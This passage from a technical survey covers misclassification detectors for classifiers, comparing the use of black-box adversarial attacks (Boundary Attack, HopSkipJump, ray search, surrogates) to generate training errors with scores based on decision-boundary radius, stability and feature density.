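These comparisons all use images with out-of-distribution objects, whereas a misclassification detector mainly has to find errors on familiar inputs. Besnier and colleagues also ran ObsNet on the original CamVid test images, which have no pasted animals. ObsNet's AUROC was 90.3%, compared with 88.6% for ConfidNet and 84.4% for the softmax baseline.

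This test uses natural errors, but it doesn't include an ObsNet trained without attacks. On CamVid OOD, ObsNet was four points ahead of ConfidNet even without attacks, so its architecture alone could explain the 1.7-point lead here.

The supplement to *Triggering Failures* provides more direct support for the argument about scarce errors. It repeats the BDD Anomaly test with a more recent segmentation network. ConfidNet's AUROC fell from 81.9% to 80.9%, which put it behind the softmax baseline, while ObsNet's rose from 82.8% to 83.0%. The supplement attributes ConfidNet's decline to the more accurate network making fewer errors for it to learn from.

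Errors are less scarce in segmentation than in image classification, though. The segmentation network misclassified 18% of the pixels in CamVid OOD. An image classifier with 50 training errors has far fewer to learn from, so it could benefit more from attacks, but ObsNet's results can't confirm this.

Later work on observer networks has stayed with segmentation. In *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2022) give the observer information about whole objects. They say that existing methods have trouble precisely locating an unknown object because those methods work pixel by pixel. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) trains an observer on artificially generated images instead of attacked ones.

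### Why not train the classifier on the attacks?

Engineers could improve the classifier itself by training it on the attacked images with the correct labels. This is called adversarial training, and *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes it as the most effective way to make a classifier resist attacks. If it works, a car recognises the pedestrian and doesn't need a warning that it may have missed one.

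The benefits might extend beyond attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. They conclude that making a classifier more robust to attacks should go together with improving its performance on realistic corruptions such as noise.

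Besnier and colleagues reply that adversarial training makes the network less accurate and still leaves it with many blind spots. It also rules out using the best existing networks as they are. To measure the loss of accuracy, they trained the segmentation network on the same kind of attacks they had used for ObsNet. The share of pixels it classified correctly fell on every dataset:

| Dataset | Normal training | Adversarial training |
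|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD | 81.8% | 73.9% |
| StreetHazards | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| BDD Anomaly | 87.0% | 85.9% |

After adversarial training, the network made over 40% more errors on CamVid OOD and about 8% more on BDD Anomaly. Some engineers might accept the smaller increase in return for a more robust network. But Besnier and colleagues report only the accuracy of the retrained networks, not how well they resist attacks or corruption, so readers can't tell from their table whether any gain in robustness justifies the extra errors.

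Their reply is also stronger for unknown objects than for ordinary errors. Training on attacks cannot teach a network to label a zebra correctly if it has no class for zebras. But a French bulldog mistaken for a cat does have a correct class, so a better classifier could get it right.

Combining the two methods is possible, but adversarial training may make errors harder to detect. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) avoids adversarial training because its detectors look for differences between the classifier's internal features for clean and attacked images, and adversarial training makes those features more alike. That argument is about detecting attacks, but a misclassification detector trained on attack-made errors would rely on some of the same differences. There is a related pattern in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), where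 the detection of out-of-distribution inputs with adversarially trained networks tends to get worse as the attacks used in training get stronger.

A detector is therefore the better choice when engineers can't retrain the classifier or can't accept lower accuracy. If they can do both, no result here rules out adversarial training as a first step, followed by a detector for the errors that remain.

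### Detectors for whole images

A few researchers have used attacked images to train detectors for image classifiers. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) trains a small network on a classifier's scores before the softmax to predict whether its answer is correct. The detector beat the softmax baseline by a large margin. But the paper lists the need to train on attacked images as one of the method's main drawbacks, and suggests looking for a way to avoid this.

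Gorbett and Blanchard trained a simpler detector, a linear support vector machine, which separates errors from correct predictions with a flat boundary. Its inputs were the classifier's softmax probabilities, sorted by size, and the activations of the layer before them. The errors came from attacks, corrupted images, out-of-distribution images and ordinary misclassifications. On CIFAR-10 the detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 on all of these combined. The classifier had misclassified only 475 ordinary test images, so natural errors were scarce here too. The combined score doesn't show whether training on attacked images made the detector any better at finding natural errors.

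The closest recent experiment is by Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*. It trains a detector on the internal activations of a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy and tests it on natural errors. Training runs for up to 40 passes through the data, in four stages:

- Passes 1 to 10 use natural errors and correct predictions.
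- Passes 11 to 20 add rotated, shifted and noisy images.
- Passes 21 to 30 add white-box attacks, some with one gradient step and some with ten.
- Passes 31 to 40 use a mixture of 50% natural images, 30% attacked images and 20% images with the other alterations.

Arunan introduced the attacks late because training on them directly was unstable. Even so, three runs that differed only in their random starting values had AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three detectors was no better than chance.

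Another reason for caution is that the softmax baseline had an AUROC of only 50.5% in this test, compared with 92% or more in the CIFAR-10 tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel and by Gogulapati, so there may be a problem with the data or the evaluation. Arunan took both the training errors and the test errors from the CIFAR-10 validation set and doesn't explain how they were kept apart. The test also had no comparison run without the attacks. Training stopped early when the results no longer improved, so some runs may have ended before the attacks began.

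ObsNet, Gorbett and Blanchard's detector and Arunan's detector were all trained on white-box attacks. No published experiment appears to have trained a misclassification detector for whole images on black-box attacks and then tested it on natural errors. The procedure needs only an altered image with a known true class and the classifier's prediction for that image. A black-box attack can provide both without access to the classifier's gradients.

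## How black-box attacks find inputs at the decision boundary

An engineer who has a classifier's weights has little reason to use a black-box attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compares how much computation several attacks needed to find the smallest change that fools an image network. DeepFool, a white-box attack, took about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image. The paper's own black-box attack took 1.2 million predictions to reach changes of a similar size.

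Often, though, only the classifier's outputs are available. A company may buy a classifier from a supplier that keeps the weights secret, or pay for a remote service that returns only the name of a class. Other classifiers have no useful gradient. A tree ensemble, often used for tabular data such as card transactions, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree's output is constant within a block of inputs and jumps at the block's edge, so the ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way the decision boundary lies.

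If a black-box classifier returns a confidence for each class, an attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing an input slightly and checking whether the confidence in the correct class falls. If the classifier returns only the predicted class, most small changes have no visible effect. Attacks on such classifiers, called decision-based or hard-label attacks, therefore have to work at the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the prediction.

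### Line search between two inputs

The simplest method needs a seed a and another input b with a different predicted class. The points on the line between them are

x(t) = (1 − t)·a + t·b, with t from 0 to 1

The prediction differs at the two ends, so it must change somewhere in between. Bisection finds the change by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends still have different predictions.

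In this example, the seed is a cat at (3, 1) and the other input is a dog at (2, 5). The animal classifier predicts "cat" whenever u is larger than v.

| Query | t | Point | Prediction | The change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (2.5, 3) | dog | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | (2.75, 2) | cat | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | (2.625, 2.5) | cat | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | (2.563, 2.75) | dog | 0.375 and 0.4375 |
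| 5 | 0.4063 | (2.594, 2.625) | dog | 0.375 and 0.4063 |
| 6 | 0.3906 | (2.609, 2.563) | cat | 0.3906 and 0.4063 |
| 7 | 0.3984 | (2.602, 2.594) | cat | 0.3984 and 0.4063 |
| 8 | 0.4023 | (2.598, 2.609) | dog | 0.3984 and 0.4023 |
| 9 | 0.4004 | (2.600, 2.602) | dog | 0.3984 and 0.4004 |
| 10 | 0.3994 | (2.601, 2.598) | cat | 0.3994 and 0.4004 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line. Reaching the same precision by testing evenly spaced points would take about a thousand queries. The true crossing is at t = 0.4, the point (2.6, 2.6).

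In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guan and Loew (2020) used lines between training inputs to study the shape of the decision boundary. Their data included tumour measurements and photographs of cats and dogs. They located each boundary crossing to within 1/256 of the line's length, which takes eight queries by bisection.

With more than two classes, the line may pass through a third class's region. Bisection still works if each step checks whether the classifier predicts the seed's class at the midpoint. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings.

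The main weakness is that the direction of the line is arbitrary. The crossing at (2.6, 2.6) is 1.65 from the seed, while the nearest point on the boundary, (2, 2), is 1.41 away. The difference is small with two measurements, but it can be much larger for a photograph, which has over a hundred thousand pixel values. Brendel and colleagues state that searching along a random direction produces changes orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks.

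### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' own method, the Boundary Attack, needs only labels but finds much smaller changes. It starts from an image of random noise that the classifier doesn't assign to the seed's class, and works back towards the seed:

1. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the seed.
2. Take a small step towards the seed.
3. If the prediction is still wrong, keep the new image. If not, return to the previous one.
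4. Repeat until the steps towards the seed become too small to matter.

The path follows the boundary because steps towards the seed keep running into it. The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the input misclassified, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are too long.

In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the typical (root-mean-square) difference from the seed started at 37% of the full brightness range. It fell to 2.4% after 1,828 queries, 0.7% after 8,272 and 0.1% after 200,667. The 1.2 million predictions are therefore needed only to make the change as small as possible. An engineer who just needs a change that people would hardly notice can stop after several thousand.

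The attack also worked on two remote Clarifai services that recognise brands and celebrities. Most of the changes there were larger, at roughly 3% to 10% per pixel, and left slight noise in some of the images.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards the image from a failed step, so it makes little use of failures. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failures and successes to work out which way the boundary faces. The attack repeats three operations.

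1. **Bisection.** Search the line between the current wrong image and the seed for x_t, a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. **Direction estimate.** Test B random points around x_t and combine the results:

   v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

Each u_b is a random direction of length 1. The value φ_b is +1 if the classifier gets x_t + δu_b wrong and −1 if it gets it right, where δ is a small distance. φ̄ is the average of these values, and subtracting it reduces the noise when x_t is not exactly on the boundary.
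3. **Step.** The attack moves from x_t in the direction v. In cycle t, the first step size it tries is the distance from x_t to the seed, divided by √t. If the classifier gets the new image right, the attack halves the step and tries again.

The sum adds directions that lead to wrong predictions and subtracts those that lead to correct ones, so v points away from the boundary into the region of wrong predictions. Stepping along v moves the image further from the seed, but it gives the next bisection a better line to search.

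The line search on the cat at (3, 1) ended at (2.6, 2.6). Suppose the attack then tests four directions from that point. Raising u or lowering v gives "cat", so φ is −1, and lowering u or raising v gives "dog", so φ is +1. The average φ is 0, and the estimated direction is (−2, 2)/3, which is perpendicular to the line u = v and points into the dog side. A step of 1.65 in that direction reaches (1.43, 3.77). Bisection between that point and the seed gives (2.28, 2.28), which is 1.47 from the seed instead of 1.65. A second cycle cuts the distance to 1.43, close to the minimum of 1.41.

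A photograph with 150,528 pixel values is much harder. Chen and colleagues use 100 random directions in the first cycle and more in later ones. This gives only a rough estimate of v, so the attack needs many cycles. The table shows their median distances as a typical change per pixel, in percent of the full range.

| Data and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
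| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 9.5% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

These are untargeted attacks. The targeted version of HopSkipJump still had a typical change of 10% on ImageNet after 5,000 queries, so an engineer who wants to choose which wrong class the model predicts needs many more queries.

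Using bisection to reach the decision boundary and estimating gradients there are both older than deep learning. *SurFree* (2021) traces these techniques to 1997 work on attacking watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image's owner, and describes HopSkipJump as very similar to one of those early attacks.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still reducing the number of queries these attacks need. Some methods use the shape of the boundary. *GeoDA*, for example, relies on the boundary being nearly flat near real data, which makes the boundary's direction easier to estimate. Others optimise the direction from the seed. They use bisection to measure the distance to the boundary along one direction, then look for a direction in which that distance is shorter. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack that uses only labels and some images of the target class, lists methods of both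 kinds among current approaches.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) speed up the search for a direction by using momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier steps. Their attack can also use gradients from surrogates, which are networks that do the same task as the target and whose weights the attacker has. With two surrogates, it reached an average distance of 9.9, or about 1.9% per pixel, after 2,000 queries on one ImageNet network. HopSkipJump's average distance was still 11.7 after 10,000 queries.

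Much of that gain came from the surrogates. Without them, the best version of the attack reached 3.9 after 10,000 queries, slightly worse than the 3.7 reached by an older method called QEBA. On a second network, the same version did much better than QEBA, reaching 4.0 against 7.0. A good surrogate is easy to find for ImageNet, where many trained networks are public, but a buyer of a specialised medical classifier may not have one.

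Another group of attacks changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only for whether each one should go up or down. RayS starts with all pixels going up, reverses blocks of them, and keeps a reversal if it brings the boundary closer. It then repeats this with smaller blocks. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate reversals with each other instead of measuring the distance to the boundary for each.

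Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improve the starting pattern by drawing it from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, which requires no queries. They then reverse the patches in this pattern instead of fixed blocks. They tested the attacks on 200 ImageNet images, changing no pixel by more than 5%.

| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Median queries, limit of 5,000 |
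|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% | 149 |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 263 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 102 |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 39 |

The medians cover successful attacks only, which explains HopSkipJump's low figure.

HopSkipJump's 21% success rate in Liu and colleagues' test looks too low. Chen and colleagues also measured the largest change to any pixel on an ImageNet network of the same type, and the median was 1.7% after 5,000 queries, so more than half of their images were within the 5% limit. Liu and colleagues may have got a lower rate because they ran the version of HopSkipJump that minimises the overall distance instead of the largest pixel change. The gap between RayS and the newer attacks is more informative, because those methods were all designed for a limit on the largest pixel change.

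### Fitting a surrogate to the classifier

An engineer without a ready-made surrogate can train one on the classifier's outputs. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, did this for classifiers of numerical tables. They were searching for real errors, but the attack would also work for generating a detector's training errors.

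They started with a Latin hypercube sample of 50,000 points. This method divides the range of each feature into 50,000 equal slices and places one point in every slice, so the sample covers each range evenly. They ran the classifier on the points and recorded its confidence in one class. They then trained a five-layer neural network to predict that confidence.

The attack moves a seed in small steps that lower the surrogate's confidence q in the seed's predicted class:

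x′ ← x′ − ε · sign(∇q(x′))

After every step, the attack runs the real classifier on x′ and stops when the real prediction changes. The surrogate only supplies the direction of each step, so a poor surrogate can make the attack take more steps but can't make it count an unchanged prediction as a success.

This update is slightly simplified. The published version increases the squared difference between the surrogate's confidence at x′ and at the seed. The squared difference has zero gradient at the seed, so an attack that followed the published version literally could not move from the seed.

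Bennette and colleagues tested the method on three support vector machines, which they treated as black boxes. The surrogate explained 99% of the variation in confidence for two of them and 86% for the third, which had ten features. The researchers expect the method to do worse as the number of features grows. For images, a Latin hypercube sample of pixel values is only coloured noise. In such cases, they suggest training the surrogate on many real unlabelled inputs.

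The same approach should work on a tree ensemble that returns confidences, since the surrogate has a gradient even if the classifier doesn't. But Bennette and colleagues used only numerical features, because they weren't sure how to attack categories such as "married" or "self-employed".

The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) handles both kinds of feature, and its search needs only labels. It first estimates how much each feature contributes to the prediction, which takes extra runs of the classifier. It then changes the influential features by increasing amounts until the prediction changes, and bisects between the last correct input and the first wrong one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the prediction stays wrong.

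A point halfway between two categories doesn't exist, so the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed value. It also keeps numbers within their valid ranges and keeps integer features as integers. Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% on models that include tree ensembles.

### The cost of a training set

Suppose an engineer wants to use attacks to generate 3,000 errors from a remote image classifier. In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. The table shows how long the attacks would take at that rate. For HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, it uses the query counts that produced a typical change of 0.6% to 0.7% on ImageNet.

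| Method | Queries per error | Total queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | 10 | 30,000 | 17 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | 180 on average | 540,000 | 5 hours |
| HopSkipJump | 5,000 | 15 million | 6 days |
| Boundary Attack | 20,000 | 60 million | 23 days |

Some methods change the input more than others. Line search takes little compute because it doesn't search for a point close to the seed, while Liu and colleagues' attack stops once every pixel is within 5% of the seed.

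The surrogate of Bennette and colleagues instead needs 50,000 queries once, for training, which would average about 17 per seed over 3,000 seeds. If every attack then took 20 steps, the total would be 110,000 queries, which would take about an hour.

Even 15 million queries may be practical when the classifier runs on the engineer's own computers. HopSkipJump tests most of its points in batches, which suits neural network hardware. The newer methods matter most when each query costs money or the service limits the query rate.

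### When the altered input is not an error

All these methods assume that the altered input has the same true class as its seed. If a large change turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog" and the detector's label of 1 is wrong.

In Guan and Loew's photographs, the boundary points look like mixtures of a cat and a dog, and it isn't clear that either class is correct. Brendel and colleagues point out that an image can count as adversarial by their definition even when the classifier's answer would make sense to a person.

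One targeted attack aimed to produce an image that looked like a particular tiger cat but that the network classified as a Dalmatian. It started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and needed about 10,000 queries before people could clearly see a cat with no trace of the dog. An engineer who stopped much earlier could have labelled the image an error when it still showed a Dalmatian and the network had classified it correctly.

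If an attack really changes an input's class, labeling the new prediction as an error teaches the detector to flag correct predictions. If this happens for 20% of 3,000 attack-made errors, the training set contains 600 such examples. Labels for ambiguous inputs can also mislead the detector. If half the animals that measure (2.6, 2.6) are dogs, the detector's estimated probability of error there should be 0.5, but the attack supplies a label of 1.

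The right limit on the change depends on the data. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the typical change is below about 3% per pixel, while Liu and colleagues limit the change in every pixel to 5%. These limits suit photographs of animals and household objects, but they may be too loose for a medical scan where the diagnosis depends on a faint mark. An expert can check a random sample of the altered images. If 10 out of 200 now belong to a different class, about 5% of the labels are probably wrong.

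Tables are harder to check by eye. Kazoom and colleagues' rules ensure that an altered record could exist, but not that its true class is unchanged. A small change to a blood test result can change a patient's true class from healthy to ill, and the classifier would then be right to change its prediction.

A strict limit also rules out seeds that lie far from the boundary, such as the cat at (3, 1).

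### Sampling both sides and choosing a depth

Bisection always ends with two inputs, one on each side of the boundary. HopSkipJump returns only the misclassified one, but an engineer can keep both without extra queries and label them 0 and 1. In the line search above, they are the points at t = 0.3994 and t = 0.4004.

A detector whose output changes smoothly will give two such close inputs almost the same estimate, about 0.5. The pairs also include no errors deeper inside the wrong region, such as the French bulldog at (3, 1).

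An engineer can reach a chosen depth by continuing along the line from the seed s through the boundary point b:

x(d) = b + d · (b − s)/‖b − s‖

A positive d gives a point past the boundary, and a negative d gives one on the seed's side. The boundary may curve back across the line, so each point needs one more query to confirm the prediction. Taking points at matching distances on both sides gives the detector altered inputs with both labels.

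If the classifier returns confidences, the engineer can use them to set the depth instead. Brendel and colleagues note that their attack accepts almost any test of success, including a threshold on confidence. Bisection can use the same test if confidence in the wrong class rises steadily along the line. The table shows the result for a cat at (1.1, 1) as u falls and v rises by equal amounts.

| Confidence in "dog" | Point | Change in each measurement |
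|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1.05, 1.05) | 0.05 |
| 75% | (0.78, 1.32) | 0.32 |
| 90% | (0.50, 1.60) | 0.60 |
| 98% | (0.08, 2.02) | 1.02 |

The label becomes less reliable as the input moves further past the decision boundary. An animal with flat ears and a muzzle twice as long as the original cat's may well be a dog, in which case the 98% confidence is justified.

The conflict is milder for image networks, where tiny changes spread over many pixels can produce a confident wrong answer, as they did in Kalita and Singh's tests. An engineer working with photographs can therefore often collect errors at several levels of confidence while keeping the change to each pixel within a strict limit.

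## The case for working from real inputs only

An attack-made error is useful only if the altered input keeps its seed's true class and resembles the errors the classifier makes in use.

Working from unaltered inputs avoids these assumptions, and those inputs already carry a lot of information about errors. The softmax baseline, for example, ranks errors well without any training. Attacks may also add little information. If the training errors all lie just past the decision boundary, the detector may mainly learn how close an input is to the boundary, which an engineer can measure directly.

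### Distance to the decision boundary

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use the distance to the boundary as a confidence score. They call it the robust radius, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The definition does not use the true class, so computing the radius requires no labels. For the animal classifier at (3, 1), lowering u by 1 and raising v by 1 reaches the boundary at (2, 2), so the radius is 1.

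Misclassified inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. On one standard image network, the median radius of misclassified images was less than a fifth that of correctly classified images.

Nobody can compute the exact radius of a large network in a reasonable time, so Yan and Weng estimate it in two ways. The slower one takes the one-step gradient attack and uses bisection to find the step size at which the prediction changes. This takes 25 runs of the classifier per image. The faster one assumes that the class scores change along a straight line:

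r(x) ≈ min_i (z_f − z_i) / s_i

In this formula, z_f is the score of the predicted class, z_i is the score of another class, and s_i is the rate at which the gap between them closes as the step grows. The minimum covers only the classes whose gap is closing. The published formula has the opposite sign in the denominator, which would leave out those classes. At (3, 1), the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 4 and closes at a rate of 4, so the estimate is again 1. In Yan and Weng's speed test, the fast estimate handled 825 images a second, compared with 952 for the softmax baseline and 60 for bisection.

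The formula shows that the radius depends on both the gaps between class scores and how quickly those gaps close as the input changes, while softmax confidence depends only on the gaps. In the animal classifier, the rate is the same everywhere, so confidence and radius rank all inputs in the same order. In a deep network the rate varies, so two images with the same confidence can have very different radii.

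An error far from the boundary still gets a large radius. The French bulldog at (3, 1) would pass, as it does with softmax.

### Training the classifier to keep its errors near the boundary

Yan and Weng then tried to widen the difference between correct and wrong predictions by changing how the classifier learns. Ordinary adversarial training increased the median radius of both groups about three to four times, and the AUROC did not improve. Their own method, Radius Aware Training, treats the two groups differently:

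L_RAT = max ℓ(x′) if f(x) = y, and min ℓ(x′) if f(x) ≠ y

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, and x′ ranges over all images within a small distance ε of the training image x. If x is correctly classified, training uses the highest loss among these images, which pushes the decision boundary away from x. If x is misclassified, training uses the lowest, so an error that a tiny change would correct adds little to the total. The full loss also includes the ordinary cross-entropy for the unaltered image.

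Radius Aware Training uses altered images only to train the classifier, always labeled with their correct classes, and does not train any detector on manufactured errors.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting natural errors, in percent.

| Data and network | Softmax, normal training | Softmax, Radius Aware Training | Radius, Radius Aware Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 89.8 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
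| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 86.7 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 84.7 |

The largest gain came on the most accurate classifier, which got 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images right. Catching 95% of its errors using softmax after normal training meant rejecting 59% of its correct predictions. Using the radius after Radius Aware Training lowered that figure to 14%, but on ImageNet the same change raised it from 46% to 53%.

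The special treatment of misclassified images may not explain much of the gain. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the radius had an AUROC of 92.6% after normal training, 95.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 95.9% after Radius Aware Training. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs, possibly because an accurate classifier gets few images wrong late in training, so the second half of the loss rarely applies.

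Yan and Weng also used Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and this could explain part of the difference from normal training. Mixup alone reached 93.4% on the WideResNet but only 89.9% on ResNet110, below the softmax baseline.

The radius estimates require the classifier's gradients. For a black-box classifier, an engineer would instead have to run an attack like HopSkipJump on every input after deployment, using thousands of queries each time. A detector trained on errors generated by attacks needs those queries only once, before deployment.

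### Whether a prediction survives small changes

A simpler test is to blur or rotate an image slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh found that a score based on six such changes was worse than softmax at finding errors on clean images, and worked out why.

Let γ be the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, and let Δ be the list of changes in the class scores when the image changes. The prediction can change only if

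γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of Δ. Moving the cat at (3, 1) to the boundary at (2, 2) changes its scores from 6 and 2 to 4 and 4. The length of Δ is 2.83, and multiplying by √2 gives exactly 4, the original margin.

The classifier's ordinary output already contains the margin, so the test can add information only if the scores of wrong predictions move more or less than those of correct predictions with the same output. Kalita and Singh checked this by grouping images with similar margins. Within these groups, how far the scores moved separated right from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of changes that left the prediction the same had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

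The radius may still be a useful score. It depends on the direction in which the prediction changes soonest, while a slight blur or rotation moves the class scores in a direction that may be largely unrelated to the nearest boundary.

The test did help when noise had corrupted the images. On four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But a combined model needed labelled examples to make use of this. Adding the stability scores to a confidence-based model raised its AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when it trained on labelled images with the same noise, by 0.067 when it trained on images that included other kinds of noise, and by only 0.009 when it trained on clean images.

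Altered copies can also help on clean images if the engineer averages the classifier's probabilities over them instead of counting changed predictions. On fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax on the original image alone.

Some errors are completely stable. Kalita and Singh tested classifiers of retinal scans on data in which 25% of the images showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, compared with only 8% of the training images. One network recognised just 12% of the drusen images, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. A stability test would miss most of these errors.

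### Unusual features

Another approach is to look for inputs unlike those the classifier learned from. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to the internal features F that a classifier computes for its training images:

p(F) = Σ_k π_k N(F; μ_k, Σ_k)

The detector models the features of the training images as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre μ_k, a spread Σ_k and a weight π_k. The mixture needs no class labels. The detector flags a new image as a likely error if its features have a low density under the mixture, because the image is then unlike the training images.

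Shao and colleagues found that in two CIFAR-100 networks, misclassified images tended to have features with lower density than correctly classified ones. A model fitted to the pixels instead barely separated the two groups, probably because it contained no information about the classifier.

Feature density was about as good as temperature-scaled softmax at finding errors on the network with 80% accuracy, but worse on the one with 73%. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the weaker network being less overconfident, which made its softmax scores more useful. Density did better than softmax on unfamiliar inputs. On the weaker network, it distinguished photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 80.6% for temperature-scaled softmax.

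A density-based detector misses errors where classes overlap. Suppose many cats and many dogs measure close to (2, 2). The density there is high, so the detector passes these animals, although the classifier gets about half of them wrong. It would also pass the bulldog at (3, 1), because the training set has many cats there. But it might flag a cat with unusually upright ears at (8, 1), even though the classifier gets that cat right.

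Shao and colleagues also tried to correct errors by moving an image's features towards denser regions and classifying them again. This fixed some mistakes but introduced others, and accuracy rose by at most 0.6 percentage points. Density is therefore only loosely related to correctness.

### Many confidence methods don't improve error detection

Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that many popular methods for calibration and out-of-distribution detection, including temperature scaling, label smoothing, energy and ODIN, either didn't help find a classifier's errors or made them harder to find. This was true of both methods that change the classifier's training and methods that adjust its outputs afterwards.

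Calibration often lowers confidence without separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Out-of-distribution methods can make a classifier underconfident on familiar inputs it gets right. Zhu and colleagues also found that a classifier can become worse at ranking its own errors as training continues. They got better results by guiding training towards flat minima, solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss.

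Later experiments mostly agree. In 2026, Kalita and Singh compared softmax with other scores on sixteen combinations of networks and datasets. Softmax had an average AUROC of 0.876 with or without temperature scaling, while energy had 0.784.

Yan and Weng tested Relative Uncertainty, a method that learns from a classifier's correct and wrong predictions which patterns of softmax probabilities suggest an error. It did worse than softmax on all five networks in the table above. On CIFAR-10, this could be because it had too few errors to learn from. It had about 1,000 labelled images, and the WideResNet would have misclassified only about 25 of them. On ImageNet, it had about 1,200 errors and was still 6 points worse than softmax.

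*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes Relative Uncertainty as one of the best methods that use only a classifier's outputs, but its own method uses the layers inside the network. The method groups each layer's activations into clusters, estimates which classes each cluster indicates, and compares the resulting pattern across layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class. Predictions with unusual patterns get low scores. The paper reports that this method beat existing ones on two image networks at detecting ordinary errors, attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

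These disagreements suggest that results depend heavily on the network and on how researchers tune each method. Kalita and Singh cite a medical image benchmark in which no score was best in every setting. An engineer would need labelled errors from the actual classifier to choose between scores.

### A ranking is not an error rate

Distance, stability and density can rank predictions usefully, but none of them is a probability. An engineer who wants to send every case with an error probability above 5% to a doctor can't tell from a radius of 0.0002 whether a case qualifies. Softmax confidence looks like a probability but is usually too high on errors. With any of these measures, the engineer has to label some real inputs to find out how often predictions with a given score are wrong.

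Kalita and Singh use unlabelled images to certify predictions as stable. They applied the six mild changes to a set of these images, recorded the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ for each, and set a threshold that roughly 95% of these values fell below. The method certifies the prediction for a new image if the image's margin exceeds the threshold. As long as the new images resemble the earlier ones, the chance that an image gets a certificate and still changes class under the six changes is at most 5%.

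The method certified an average of 23% of images over 84 runs. The classifiers were right on 98.9% of the certified images and 82.6% of the others. The certificate is therefore a useful filter, but it guarantees only stability. Kalita and Singh needed labelled images to find that 1.1% of the certified predictions were wrong.

### Borrowing errors from other classifiers

A detector can also learn from the natural errors of other classifiers. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents SPROUT, which does this. SPROUT is a wrapper, a program that sits around a classifier and withholds predictions it rates as unreliable. It needs the classifier's predicted class and probabilities, but not its weights.

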